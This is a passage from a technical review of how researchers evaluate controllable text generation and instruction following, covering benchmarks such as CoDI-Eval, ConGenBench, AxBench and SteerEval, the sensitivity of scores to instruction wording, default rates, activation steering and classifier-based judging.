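| Wording of the constraint | Usually none | Many possible wordings |
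| Main causes of failure | A weak control method | Misreading, missing knowledge or inability |
| Fluency | Perplexity and human ratings | Often not measured |
| Control strength | A number that researchers can vary | No direct equivalent |
| Worked examples | Rare | Optional |
| Default rate | A standard baseline | Usually missing |

Researchers using CoDI-Eval keep the instructions fixed and change the model, which makes a difference in scores harder to explain. GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B-chat differ in their training text and later training, among other things, so nobody can trace the 12-point gap between their scores to any one difference.

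Researchers can still use instructions to test a method if they hold the model fixed. Zhu and colleagues did this with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which scored 73.16% as released, 81.54% after ordinary fine-tuning of all its parameters, and 82.78% after their own form of fine-tuning. CognacGen, which like PPLM adjusts probabilities during writing, accepts COGNAC's written instructions. Zhu and colleagues therefore overstated the case when they left out PPLM and similar methods on the grounds that these extend a given opening and so can't take an instruction-following test. The older methods' results are hard to compare mainly because researchers obtained them with GPT-2, which was never trained to follow instructions.

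Writing the constraint in the instruction made it possible to test models that outsiders can reach only through a company's online interface (an API). PPLM and DExperts require access to a model's workings, but an instruction test requires only the reply. However, researchers have less control over the test conditions. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models. They ran nine at a temperature of 0.2 but had to use whatever settings the services accepted for the other four, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

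### How much the wording matters

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a model's score changes when only the wording of the instruction changes. They wrote 100 short questions, each requiring an answer of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and worded the length requirement in several ways. Each model answered every version three times, and the same program counted the words. The table gives the results for 11 models. The researchers excluded two Gemini models whose recorded outputs almost never passed.

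| Wording, for a target of eight words | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly eight words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight | 28.9% |

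The plain wording scored 49.2% when repeated in a second experiment, so chance can't account for a drop of 20 points. The worst wording tested, "Use no word count except" followed by the target, scored 18.7%.

An ordinary positive sentence did nearly as badly as the odd negative one. Across nine models, the score was 54.9% for "Answer using exactly" followed by the target, 36.7% for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly" followed by the target, and 33.8% for the "avoid using any number" wording. The position of the number seems to matter, though the longer sentence also differs in other ways.

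The best wording depends on the constraint. When the models had to use a given keyword exactly once, success fell from 77.4% with a positive instruction to 44.3% with an "avoid" instruction. When the answer had to be 8 to 12 words long, success fell only from 89.4% to 80.6%. But when the answer had to be valid JSON, a data format with strict punctuation, the "avoid" wording did best, at 20.6% compared with 13.1%.

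Wording also affects how models rank. Switching from the plain wording to "Use no word count except" reversed the order of 24.1% of model pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth. Some of these pairs have nearly equal scores and would swap by chance even between two runs of the same wording. Claude Opus 4.8's four-place drop is harder to explain by chance.

Everyday rephrasing appears to do less damage to strong models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with IFEval, a widely used set of 541 prompts with program-checked constraints. A language model rephrased each prompt three times without changing the task or the constraint. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, and for 90.4% it passed the original and all three rephrasings. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the figures were 61.6% and 48.4%.

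These figures measure consistency, not average accuracy. If GPT-5 failed 4.1% of the prompts in each wording, and never the same prompt twice, it would pass all four versions only 83.6% of the time. The 90.4% could therefore occur even if rephrasing didn't lower average accuracy. Dong and colleagues' larger headline drop, from 95.9% to 78.4% for GPT-5, also includes prompts with an added distraction or a changed constraint, so it overstates the effect of wording even more.

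The two studies are consistent with each other. Many of IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint are easy for current models, while Zhan and colleagues chose one that models meet only half the time. An awkward instruction is more likely to make a model fail if the model barely succeeds with a plain one.

CoDI-Eval uses many wordings, so its average score depends less on any single template. But its results can't show how much a particular wording lowers the score, because instructions with different wordings usually have different constraints too. Measuring that requires testing the same constraint in several wordings, as Zhan and colleagues did.

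### Misunderstanding, missing knowledge and inability

Chen, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions for texts of 10 or 200 words to find out whether models misread length instructions or can't carry them out. Performance improved by 20% for 10 words and by 1% for 200. The two instructions are equally easy to understand, so training should have helped with both if misreading had been the main problem. The researchers concluded that the model has an intrinsic difficulty with length.

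That reading is reasonable for 200 words. The 10-word result is ambiguous, because the training may have taught LLaMA-7B either what the instruction meant or how to stop at the tenth word. LLaMA-7B is also a small base model, so its limits are weak evidence about the models people now use.

COGNAC suggests that models also fail because they lack knowledge. A model that doesn't know who was a politician can't reliably leave politicians out, even if it understands the request. With control codes there is no instruction to misread, yet CognacGen still failed on 64.2% of the Wikidata items. When Chen, Li and colleagues replaced the lists of names GPT-2 XL had produced from memory with correct lists from the database, the failure rate fell to 27.0%, so more than half of the failures had come from missing knowledge.

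Comparing wordings gives better evidence about whether a model is unable to do a task, because a model that succeeds with one wording must be able to do it. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, about 71% of answers failed under the "avoid using any number" instruction, compared with about 51% under the plain instruction. So at least 20 of those 71 percentage points must be due to something other than inability.

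It is less clear that misreading explains them. Five people judged what each of the six wordings in the table required, and for each wording at least 90% of the judgements were "exactly" the target number. They were also unanimous about another sentence, "Your answer should have no length other than" the target, but the models did 12.2 points worse with it than with the plain wording. Their agreement shows that the sentence is clear to people, but not that the models understood it.

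The kind of error can help show whether a model misread the instruction. When seven models had to use a keyword exactly once, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8% with the positive instruction to 58.9% with the "avoid" instruction, while repeated use stayed uncommon. The models seem to have often misread the "avoid" instruction as a ban on the word. Errors in length are harder to interpret because a nine-word answer could come from a misread instruction or a miscount.

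### Fluency, control strength and worked examples

The early instruction tests kept the fluency measures used for prompt continuation. Chen, Li and colleagues reported perplexity, repetition and copying from the example sentences. On the WordNet test items, steering GPT-2 XL with CognacGen raised its pass rate from 12.0% to 32.4% and improved perplexity from 57.7 to 51.7, but it also made the text more repetitive, raising the repetition score for pairs of words from 0.03 to 0.13. InstructGPT, a much larger model trained to follow instructions, did better than CognacGen on all three measures, with a pass rate of 49.0%, a perplexity of 28.3 and a repetition score of 0.05.

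CoDI-Eval's main score leaves out fluency by choice, since fluency can still be measured when the constraint is written in the instruction. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) reports distinct-n and a fluency score for both older control methods and a prompted LLaMa2. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a reply was good, even though there is less need to check whether a modern chat model can write grammatical sentences.

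Control strength is harder to carry over to instructions. A researcher can raise the exponent in DExperts in small steps, but an instruction can express strength only through words such as "slightly" and "extremely", and nobody knows in advance how much their effects will differ for a given model. Researchers could still plot accuracy against fluency for a series of such words, but the points would depend on the wording as well as the strength.

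Another way to adjust a model's behavior with instructions is to put worked examples before the request. Chen, Xu and colleagues added five examples to each CoDI-Eval instruction and tested 16 models with and without them. With the examples, eight models improved and eight got worse, with changes ranging from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 4. The outputs also became more alike for 14 of the 16. In the 2026 comparison with older methods, LLaMa2 controlled both sentiment and topic better without examples.

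The relevance of the examples is probably part of the explanation. Most examples in the CoDI-Eval prompts had little to do with the request that followed. In a small follow-up with 100 requests for an exact length, GPT-3.5-turbo got 8% right without examples. Randomly chosen examples lowered this by 4 points, and examples of about the right length raised it by 7. Training also matters. InstructCTG was trained with examples before half of its instructions, and it scored about 4 points higher with examples than without them on constraints that were not in its training data.

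### The default rate

A pass rate can be high because a model follows instructions or because it would have produced the same kind of text anyway. The default rate separates the two. For a task $x$ and a constraint $c$, let

$$d = P(\text{output meets } c \mid x), \qquad s = P(\text{output meets } c \mid x \text{ and a request for } c)$$

Here $d$ is the default rate, $s$ is the score that benchmarks report, and $s - d$ is the effect of asking. Suppose a model writes cheerful travel messages 85% of the time by default and 95% of the time when a user asks for cheerfulness. It scores 95%, but the request raised the rate by only 10 percentage points. A model that went from 5% to 75% would score lower, even though the request raised its rate by 70 points.

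Tests of prompt continuation usually reported $d$ as the result for unsteered GPT-2, and the negative prompts in the DExperts test kept $d$ near zero. COGNAC retained some of this bias toward violating the constraint, because Chen, Li and colleagues forbade the category that GPT-2 XL was most likely to write about in the Wikidata items. The example sentences can also make violations more likely, since they may break the constraint themselves. In the item about British citizens who are not politicians, two of the three examples are prime ministers.

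Later instruction benchmarks mostly report only $s$. Measuring $d$ usefully on CoDI-Eval would be hard, because many of the instructions contain nothing but the constraint. Without its constraint, "I need some positive text, please" becomes a request for some text. Still, the default rate surely varies between tasks. A model asked for any text will rarely write about fitness, one of 18 topics, but it may well write something positive. Equal scores on the two tasks would then reflect different amounts of control.

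*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) revived the idea for coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks. An agent told to run the tests after every change might have run them anyway. To find such cases, the researchers had nine models do tasks with a rule withheld. If at least five models behaved the same way, the researchers labeled the rule as in line with the models' default behavior, against it, or neutral. This settled the labels for 287 of the 642 rules in their library, and many of the others rest on human judgement.

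They then tested 12 models with the rules in place. Every model did worse on rules that go against the default than on all rules together, by 3.6 to 7.4 points (5.81 on average). These figures understate the gap between rules against the default and the other rules, because rules against the default made up 52% of the verdicts in the overall score. If the remaining 48% account for the whole difference, that gap is about $5.81 / 0.48 \approx 12$ points.

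An LLM judge was used for 86.8% of the verdicts, and its reliability is doubtful. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the two agreed on only 62.1% of 116 comparable verdicts. But the main result doesn't depend on the judge. Where programs alone decided the verdict, all 12 models again did worse on rules against the default, by an average of 13.09 points.

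Habit may not be the only cause of the gap, since a rule that most models don't follow unprompted may also be harder to follow. The labels are also less precise than a default rate, because they record what most of the nine models did, and only five of those nine were among the 12 that Huang and colleagues tested. A model could therefore get credit for following a rule labeled as against the default when it would have followed that rule unprompted.

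## Plain instructions compared with dedicated control methods

Researchers developed DExperts and similar control methods for base models such as GPT-2, where naming the desired property in the prompt did little. Ashok and Póczos tested whether such methods still help once the model can simply be asked. They compiled a collection of 17 task datasets called ConGenBench and used part of it to compare requests with four control methods. All four multiply the probability of each candidate next token by a score for how well that token serves the constraint. They differ in where the score comes from:

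- FUDGE trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will meet the constraint, and uses the prediction as the score.
- NeuroLogic looks ahead instead. For each candidate token, it writes out the most likely continuation and scores how well the result meets the constraint.
- DExperts uses the ratio between the probabilities that its expert and anti-expert models assign to the token.
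- Air-decoding uses the same kind of ratio but evens it out, because too strong a push can wreck a text's fluency.

### Sentiment, topic and style

The study also had five baselines: the model's default output, reranking (which keeps whichever of several outputs a classifier scores highest), a plain request, a request with two worked examples, and the first author's own texts. Ashok and Póczos tuned the control methods by trying a range of settings on the sentiment task and scoring five outputs for each, but they did not refine the requests, which were as simple as "Make the output exciting".

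Most tests used Mistral 7B Instruct. Each method produced one text for each of 50 prompts (20 for the topic task). Three crowd workers rated every text from 1 to 10 on how well it met the constraint and, separately, on fluency. The table gives the average constraint ratings. In the sentiment column, the last three figures come from the base version of Mistral 7B.

| Method | Positive | World news | Exciting | Sensationalist |
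|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (first author) | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.44 | 7.24 |
| Plain request | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.53 | 7.20 |
| Request with examples | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.55 | 7.04 |
| Reranking | 7.67 | 7.16 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.53 | 7.21 | 7.03 | 6.93 |
| FUDGE | 7.49 | 7.14 | 6.97 | 7.18 |
| DExperts | 7.39 | 7.20 | 6.84 | 6.91 |
| Air-decoding | 7.02 | 6.97 | 6.72 | 6.49 |
| Default output | 7.26 | 6.79 | 6.76 | 7.08 |

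The plain request beat every control method in every column. Raters also found the texts it produced more fluent, though sometimes by only a few hundredths of a point.

It is hard to tell whether chance could explain any one gap, because the paper reports an average standard deviation of 0.51 for the sentiment ratings without specifying what it measures. If it is the spread among the 50 texts, each method's average has a standard error of about $0.51/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.07$, and the gap of 0.58 between the request and NeuroLogic is far too large to be due to chance. If it is the uncertainty in each average, the gap is barely larger than that uncertainty, so it could be due to chance. In either case, the request's lead of 0.07 over the human writer is small enough to be due to chance.

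The agreement between tests is better evidence than any single gap. Ashok and Póczos also tested toxicity avoidance, and ran the toxicity and sentiment tasks on two more 7B models, Falcon and MPT. In all nine combinations of model and task, the better of the two kinds of request beat the best control method. The lead was 0.02 for sensationalism and between 0.33 and 0.68 for the other eight. However, they ran the control methods only on the base versions of Falcon and MPT, so the gaps for these two models partly reflect a difference between models.

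The sensationalism task could hardly have distinguished the methods, because the default output scored 7.08 and the human writer 7.24, leaving almost no room for improvement. The sentiment task has the same problem to a lesser degree. On that task, reranking, which picks among finished texts, also beat NeuroLogic and FUDGE, which steer each token, when all were used with Mistral Instruct.

Ashok and Póczos conclude that plain requests match human performance on most stylistic tasks. Their human baseline is one person, whose texts they offer only as an approximation of an average competent writer's. A professional copywriter might have scored higher, if the raters were willing to give scores much above 8. On very short ironic stories, this writer scored higher for irony than the plain request did, 7.91 against 7.65, but the spread on that task was 0.61. FUDGE and NeuroLogic have no scores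 for irony because they were too slow. FUDGE needed 14 hours to write five stories, and NeuroLogic had not finished one after 24 hours.

The study leaves out the useful combination of a control method and a plain request. The paper lists request wordings only for the two prompting baselines, so the control methods presumably had to work without a request. The results show that asking works better than these methods do alone, but not whether FUDGE would improve a text that the model had also been asked to make positive.

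### Numbers of words and sentences

For structural constraints, a program did the checking. These are the success rates for Mistral 7B Instruct on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts:

| Constraint | Reranking | Plain request | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 words | 2% | 72% | 5% |
| Exactly 5 words | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| Exactly 10 words | 0% | 14% | 9% |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 6% | 88% | 50% |
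| Exactly 2 sentences | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| 2 to 3 sentences | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Exactly 2 verbs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No pronouns | 100% | 100% | 100% |

NeuroLogic did best where the model's ordinary output was already close to the target. Reranking, which only chooses among ordinary continuations, produced two or three sentences 94% of the time, so NeuroLogic had little left to correct. Ordinary continuations almost never stop within five words. Asking the model to stop that early worked most of the time, but using NeuroLogic did not.

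The small differences in the table are unreliable. With 50 prompts, the gap between 92% and 100% is four texts. If the two methods were equally good, all four failures would come from the request about 6% of the time. Ashok and Póczos repeated the test on four other sets of prompts. When the text had to be exactly two sentences long, NeuroLogic did better in two of those sets, tied in one and did worse in one. Its lead on exactly three sentences is more reliable because it appeared in all five sets. For exactly five words, the request succeeded between 0% and 34% of the time, depending on the prompts. For exactly ten words, NeuroLogic was ahead in two of the five sets. NeuroLogic's rates may also be based on a different number of texts, because 3% is not a possible score out of 50.

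The prompt's wording may have made the plain instruction less effective. The paper's only template for structural constraints sets a range "between" a lower and an upper number. If Ashok and Póczos also used it for exact counts, they told the model to write "between 5 and 5" words when they wanted exactly 5.

The scores in the bottom two rows probably reflect the checker more than the methods. All three methods scored 0% for exactly two verbs, 0% for exactly one noun and nearly always 100% for no pronouns, on all five sets of prompts. One of those sets consists of everyday stories about named people, which are hard to continue without a "he" or a "she". A program that almost always counted zero nouns, verbs and pronouns would produce this pattern. The paper's description of the verb task as a catastrophic failure of the models is therefore doubtful.

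### Small models trained for the task

A developer can also train a small model for a particular constraint instead of steering a model as it writes. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared chat models with two fine-tuned models and with Diffusion-LM. Diffusion-LM starts from random noise and refines a whole text in steps while a classifier guides it towards the constraint. The chat models received one-line requests for a sentence about a topic, an Amazon review with one to five stars, or a sentence containing certain keywords. A classifier built on GPT-3.5 assessed topic and sentiment, and the keyword score was the percentage of requested keywords that appeared.

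| Model | Topic | Sentiment | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5 (3B) | 67.3 | 83.9 | 94.8 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5B) | 63.4 | 76.5 | 88.9 |
| Diffusion-LM | 68.9 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| LLaMA-7B (base model), request only | 45.3 | 58.4 | 83.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, with examples | 63.5 | 85.1 | 93.0 |
| Falcon-7B, request only | 61.9 | 81.0 | 92.1 |
| ChatGPT, request only | 66.4 | 84.5 | 97.3 |
| ChatGPT, with examples | 88.4 | 90.3 | 98.1 |

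When Sun and colleagues gave ChatGPT only a request, it scored 2.5 points below Diffusion-LM on topic, 0.8 above on sentiment and 4.1 above on keywords. These figures don't support their claim that ChatGPT beats Diffusion-LM by a large margin even without examples. The large margin, 19.5 points on topic, appears only when ChatGPT also saw examples. Part of that margin may come from the judge, a GPT-3.5 classifier closely related to ChatGPT, because five examples for each topic could show ChatGPT how such a classifier separates topics.

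Still, it was notable in 2023 that ChatGPT matched the dedicated methods on some constraints, because it needed only a one-sentence instruction, while the fine-tuned models and Diffusion-LM needed training data for each kind of constraint. Chat models did not match them on every constraint, and the fine-tuned GPT-2 remained clearly better at meeting exact word counts.

Examples helped every model in this test, unlike on CoDI-Eval, probably because they came from the same task as the request. The base model, LLaMA-7B, gained the most, and its sentiment score rose to ChatGPT's level. Sun and colleagues think this suggests that instruction tuning mainly gets a model used to requests in ordinary language and adds little to what it can do.

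### Steering in place of the instruction

The control methods that researchers now study most act on the model's internal activity, as PPLM did. PPLM works out a new adjustment for every token. Activation steering usually computes one vector beforehand and adds it at every step. In a common version, the researcher gives the model $N$ questions twice, with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", and records the activity in one layer just before the answer begins. The steering vector $v$ is the average difference:

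$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the recordings for question $i$ with and without the instruction. When the model answers a new question that contains no instruction, the researcher replaces its activity $h$ with $h'$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

*RealControlBench* measures how well such vectors replace the instruction. It builds vectors for five constraints from 100 questions and tests them on 200 others, using three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. An answer passes if a program confirms that it meets the constraint and an LLM judge rates it coherent and adequate. With the instruction in the prompt, the models' average pass rates ranged from 89.9% to 95.6%. With the best steering method for each model, they ranged from 28.0% to 39.3%. With neither, they were 3.2% or less.

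The averages hide large differences between constraints. Each range below covers the three models, with the best steering method for each:

| Constraint | Instruction | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 88.5–97.5% | 82.5–89.5% |
| No commas | 91.0–95.0% | 31.0–63.5% |
| One sentence | 86.0–94.0% | 13.0–71.0% |
| Ends with a question | 89.0–94.0% | 3.5–15.5% |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 91.5–97.5% | 0% |

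The steering figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer and strength for each constraint using the same 200 questions on which they report results. Even so, no method produced the fixed ending.

Timing may explain the difference. Lowercase applies to every word, so adding the same vector throughout the answer suits it. A required closing sentence matters only at the end, where the model must produce a specific string. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a prompt changes a model's activity as it writes, and found strong effects on some tokens and almost none on others, a pattern that a constant vector can't reproduce. The moment of recording may matter too. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that changing only the source of the recordings substantially changes success, and that the best sources are moments when the model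 is about to produce the behavior. The recordings in the *RealControlBench* test come from the start of the answer, which is the right moment for lowercase but far too early for a closing sentence.

### Broad aims and exact wording

Steering does better when the target is broad. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, introduced SteerEval, which tests the same aim at three levels of detail. In one example, the model should first express autonomy, then express it by describing choices as self-made, and finally use the word "self-authored". An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 4 for the target, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and the three scores are combined in a harmonic mean. If the scores are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the result is

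$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

A score of 0 on any of them makes the total 0, so a model can't make up for ignoring the question by hitting the target.

The next table shows the published scores for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over language features, personality and sentiment. DiffMean is the average-difference vector described above, and RePS trains its vector on pairs of good and bad answers.

| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
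|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Plain request | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The three methods perform about equally well on broad aims, but DiffMean does no better than the model without any intervention when the constraint is exact wording. The other two models in the study show the same decline, and RePS falls further on them. These results are consistent with *RealControlBench*, where the only constraint that steering handled well was the least specific about which words to use.

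Whether steering or prompting works better also depends on the kind of content. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for a prompted Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and the prompted model scored 89.1. The paper's explanation is that a steering vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but does not easily add knowledge. Naming a person in the prompt lets the model use what it has learned about them.

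Prompting had a larger advantage in an earlier, larger test. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had two Gemma 2 models answer ordinary instructions while working in one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The score is again a harmonic mean, but it ranges from 0 to 2. Prompting averaged 0.894, the best steering method 0.543 and DiffMean 0.239. Many of the concepts were narrow, which Xu and colleagues say helps explain why prompting did so well.

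Prompting also gained more from a larger model than steering did. In one layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, prompting scored 0.698 and the best steering method 0.633. In the 9-billion-parameter version, prompting rose to about 1.07, while steering reached at most 0.630. If that trend continues, prompting's lead would be wider in today's largest models, but AxBench, SteerEval and *RealControlBench* tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

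Some of the gap was due to weak steering methods. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many features that a researcher can turn up or down, scored particularly low on AxBench. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labeled data to choose and label the features, which brought these methods close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. LoRA averaged 0.615 in the original test, so matching it would still leave them well behind prompting.

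Two other improvements borrow from prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte had a model write answers with an instruction in the prompt, then trained a small add-on to reproduce the instruction's effect on each token. Their method compared favorably with prompting on AxBench and on personas. It can surpass the prompt it copies because training can exclude answers where the prompt failed. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only at the end of the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer, sometimes at a single token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to the model's other abilities, and the balance between the two was competitive with prompting. It also influenced the format of a final answer that followed long reasoning, so steering may be able to satisfy a constraint on the ending.

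### Precise degrees and constraints outside the prompt

Words such as "slightly" can't specify a precise degree of a property, but a researcher can set steering strength to any value. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built a steering vector for brevity and asked Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, for a film plot. As they raised the strength from 0 to 5, 10, 20 and 40, the plot shrank from 324 words to 228, 203, 81 and 23.

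A given steering strength has no fixed effect, though. Doubling the strength from 5 to 10 removed 25 words and doubling it again removed 122, so someone who wants 150 words has to search for the right setting and may need a different one for the next question. In both AxBench and SteerEval, stronger steering also made models worse at following the user's instruction, much as stronger control made GPT-2 less fluent. Neither benchmark tests whether a model hits a requested intermediate degree, so the evidence that steering is more precise comes mainly from demonstrations like the film plot.

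A developer may also want to keep a constraint out of the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte note that prompts are open to prompt injection, in which hostile text in the input overrides the developer's instructions. A steering vector contains no text to override. But for exact requirements, steering alone is less reliable than an instruction. When Stolfo and colleagues removed formatting instructions from the prompt and steered instead, four small models complied about 30% of the time. The models complied about 10% of the time with neither instructions nor steering, and 60–90% of the time with the instruction alone.

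They also combined a request with a control method, which ConGenBench did not test. Adding steering to the formatting instruction clearly improved results for two of the four models. Adding the brevity vector improved Phi-3's compliance with every length limit from one to five sentences. A control method can therefore improve compliance beyond what instructions alone achieve, at least with small models that often fail.

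Stolfo and colleagues first tried to steer models away from banned words by adding vectors built from instructions such as "ensure the word does not appear". This made the banned words more likely, apparently because the vectors represented the word but not the negation. Subtracting a vector for including the word worked better. In most cases steering lowered the quality of the answers slightly, about as much as adding a written instruction did, but in a few it made the model repeat itself or produce nonsense.

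## Judging soft constraints: sentiment, topic and tone

A happy text can express the writer's happiness, describe happy events or cheer up the reader, and it may do one without the others. CoDI-Eval's seed instructions include a request for a message that "elicits feelings of" a given sentiment and another for text that "expresses" it, but the same classifiers score the responses to both. A topic constraint such as "about travel" is just as ambiguous, because a story can mention a journey without being mainly about one.

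### One story, three procedures

Suppose a user asks for a happy story about travel, and a model replies:

> Mira had planned the trip to Lisbon with her father, but he died in March. She went alone in June and cried through most of the first two days. On the last morning she rode the yellow tram he used to talk about, and caught herself smiling.

A topic classifier like CoDI-Eval's gives each topic a separate score between 0 and 1, and a text passes if the requested topic scores above 0.5. A story that scores 0.8 for travel and 0.6 for family would count as being about both. Sentiment classifiers usually give scores that add up to 1, so a higher score for one label leaves less for the others. A story that scores 0.6 for sadness and 0.3 for joy would fail if the requested sentiment were joy. The rule for turning scores into a verdict can also matter. If three labels score 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25,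 the first would pass under a rule that accepts the highest score, but not under one that requires a score above 0.5.

A classifier's scores are its confidence in each label, given the examples it learned from. Raising the threshold for a pass leads to fewer false passes and more false failures. Whether a sad story with a hopeful ending counts as happy depends on how people labeled the training examples, not on the threshold, and those people may never have seen such a story.

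An evaluator using an LLM judge can settle the question in the wording of the criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) print a typical prompt in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The judge sees the conversation and one criterion, and has to answer true or false. If the criterion has several parts, the text must meet all of them. A judge would probably pass Mira's story on "The story ends happily" and fail it on "The story is happy throughout". If the criterion is only "The story is happy", judges have to pick an interpretation and may pick different ones.

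Human raters also interpret texts differently. If three people rated the story 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 for happiness, the average would be 5, the same as if all three had rated it 5. Ashok and Póczos screened their raters with a few easy texts and rejected the work of anyone whose answer fell outside an acceptable range. This removes careless raters but can't resolve an honest disagreement about how much an ending counts. The answer options also affect the results, as the "neither" option did in the PPLM tests.

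Mira's story could therefore fail with the classifier, pass with the judge and get a middling score from people, without any of them being wrong.

### CoDI-Eval's classifiers

CoDI-Eval uses classifiers to judge sentiment and topic because human evaluation is slow and expensive. The sentiment task has nine labels. One classifier, trained on tweets, distinguishes positive, negative and neutral responses, and another distinguishes anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. A third classifier covers 18 topics and was trained on TweetTopic, the collection of labeled tweets that the topics come from. For the task that combines a sentiment with a topic, a response passes only if the classifiers assign it both requested labels.

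Many topic labels are pairs, such as "travel & adventure". The instruction may mention only travel, only adventure or both, but the classifier always uses the combined label. A response about an adventure close to home could therefore pass when the user asked for travel.

Chen and colleagues validated the classifiers against their own judgments. They sampled 100 instructions per task and collected 200 responses from GPT-3.5-turbo, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The first two columns of numbers below follow from their results. The last two are estimates, which assume that the researchers passed the same share of responses as the classifiers did and that the sample resembled the full test.

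| Task | Agreement with people | Disagreements in 200 | Agreement if a checker passed everything | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 94.5% | 11 | about 89% | about 0.73 |
| Topic | 98.5% | 3 | about 96% | about 0.80 |
| Both | 89.5% | 21 | about 74% | about 0.73 |

The 98.5% for topic overstates how well the checker did. GPT-3.5-turbo nearly always stayed on topic, so a checker that approved every response would have done almost as well. After the correction for chance, agreement is good in all three tasks and differs little between them, so the 89.5% for the combined task is a better result than it appears.

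The check covers only one model, though, and small differences between models may depend on the classifier's mistakes. GPT-4 scored 91.6% on sentiment and GPT-3.5-turbo 88.0%. The 3.6-point gap is smaller than the 5.5% of verdicts on which people and the classifier disagreed. If the mistakes affected both models equally, the ranking would stay the same, but nobody checked GPT-4's responses.

### Twenty continuations without a failure

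The toxicity task is still prompt continuation, with an instruction added in front. A model might receive "Write a non-toxic continuation for:" followed by a non-toxic half-sentence from RealToxicityPrompts. The model writes 20 continuations of each half-sentence, one for each wording of the instruction, and passes only if all 20 score at most 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective API.

This rule is much stricter than an average. If every continuation independently has a probability $p$ of exceeding the threshold, then

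$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-p)^{20}$$

Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, passed on 20.2% of the half-sentences. Under this formula, that implies that about 7.7% of its continuations were toxic, not 80%. GPT-4's score of 93.6% implies a rate of 0.3%. The formula ignores that some openings are riskier than others, but it explains why scores range from 6% to 94% on this task and only from 54% to 92% on the sentiment task.

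### Classifiers on unfamiliar text

A classifier learns which features of its training texts go with each label, and those features may mean something else in other texts. "Unpredictable" is praise for a film plot but a complaint about a car's brakes. Ashok and Póczos argue that this problem, called domain shift, affects nearly all work on controllable generation. Researchers have often trained sentiment classifiers on film reviews and applied them to text that resembles chat or news. CoDI-Eval applies classifiers trained on tweets to chatbot prose, which tends to be longer and more polished, with fewer of the outbursts and emojis that make a tweet's mood obvious.

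Some of CoDI-Eval's topic scores are hard to explain by ability alone. Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, scored 92.9%, while GPT-4-turbo scored 88.6%. Each model was tested on 1,000 instructions, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4-turbo may have strayed from the topic more often, or its prose may have been harder for a classifier trained on tweets to recognize. Only a human check of its responses could distinguish these explanations. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the human check suggests that domain shift did little harm. But in the style-transfer study by Li and colleagues, one classifier's ranking of systems was unrelated to the human ranking on one of three datasets.

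Ashok and Póczos raise two further problems. First, a ready-made classifier fixes what "positive" or "toxic" means, and a researcher with a slightly different meaning in mind can't change it. Second, the labels may occur in different proportions. In the training data behind most toxicity classifiers, fewer than 15% of the comments are toxic. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on texts of which 15% are toxic, and someone uses it where half are toxic. A text with a score of 0.3 passes the usual threshold, but its actual probability of being toxic is now about 71%. (This assumes that toxic and harmless texts look the same in both places and only their proportions differ.)

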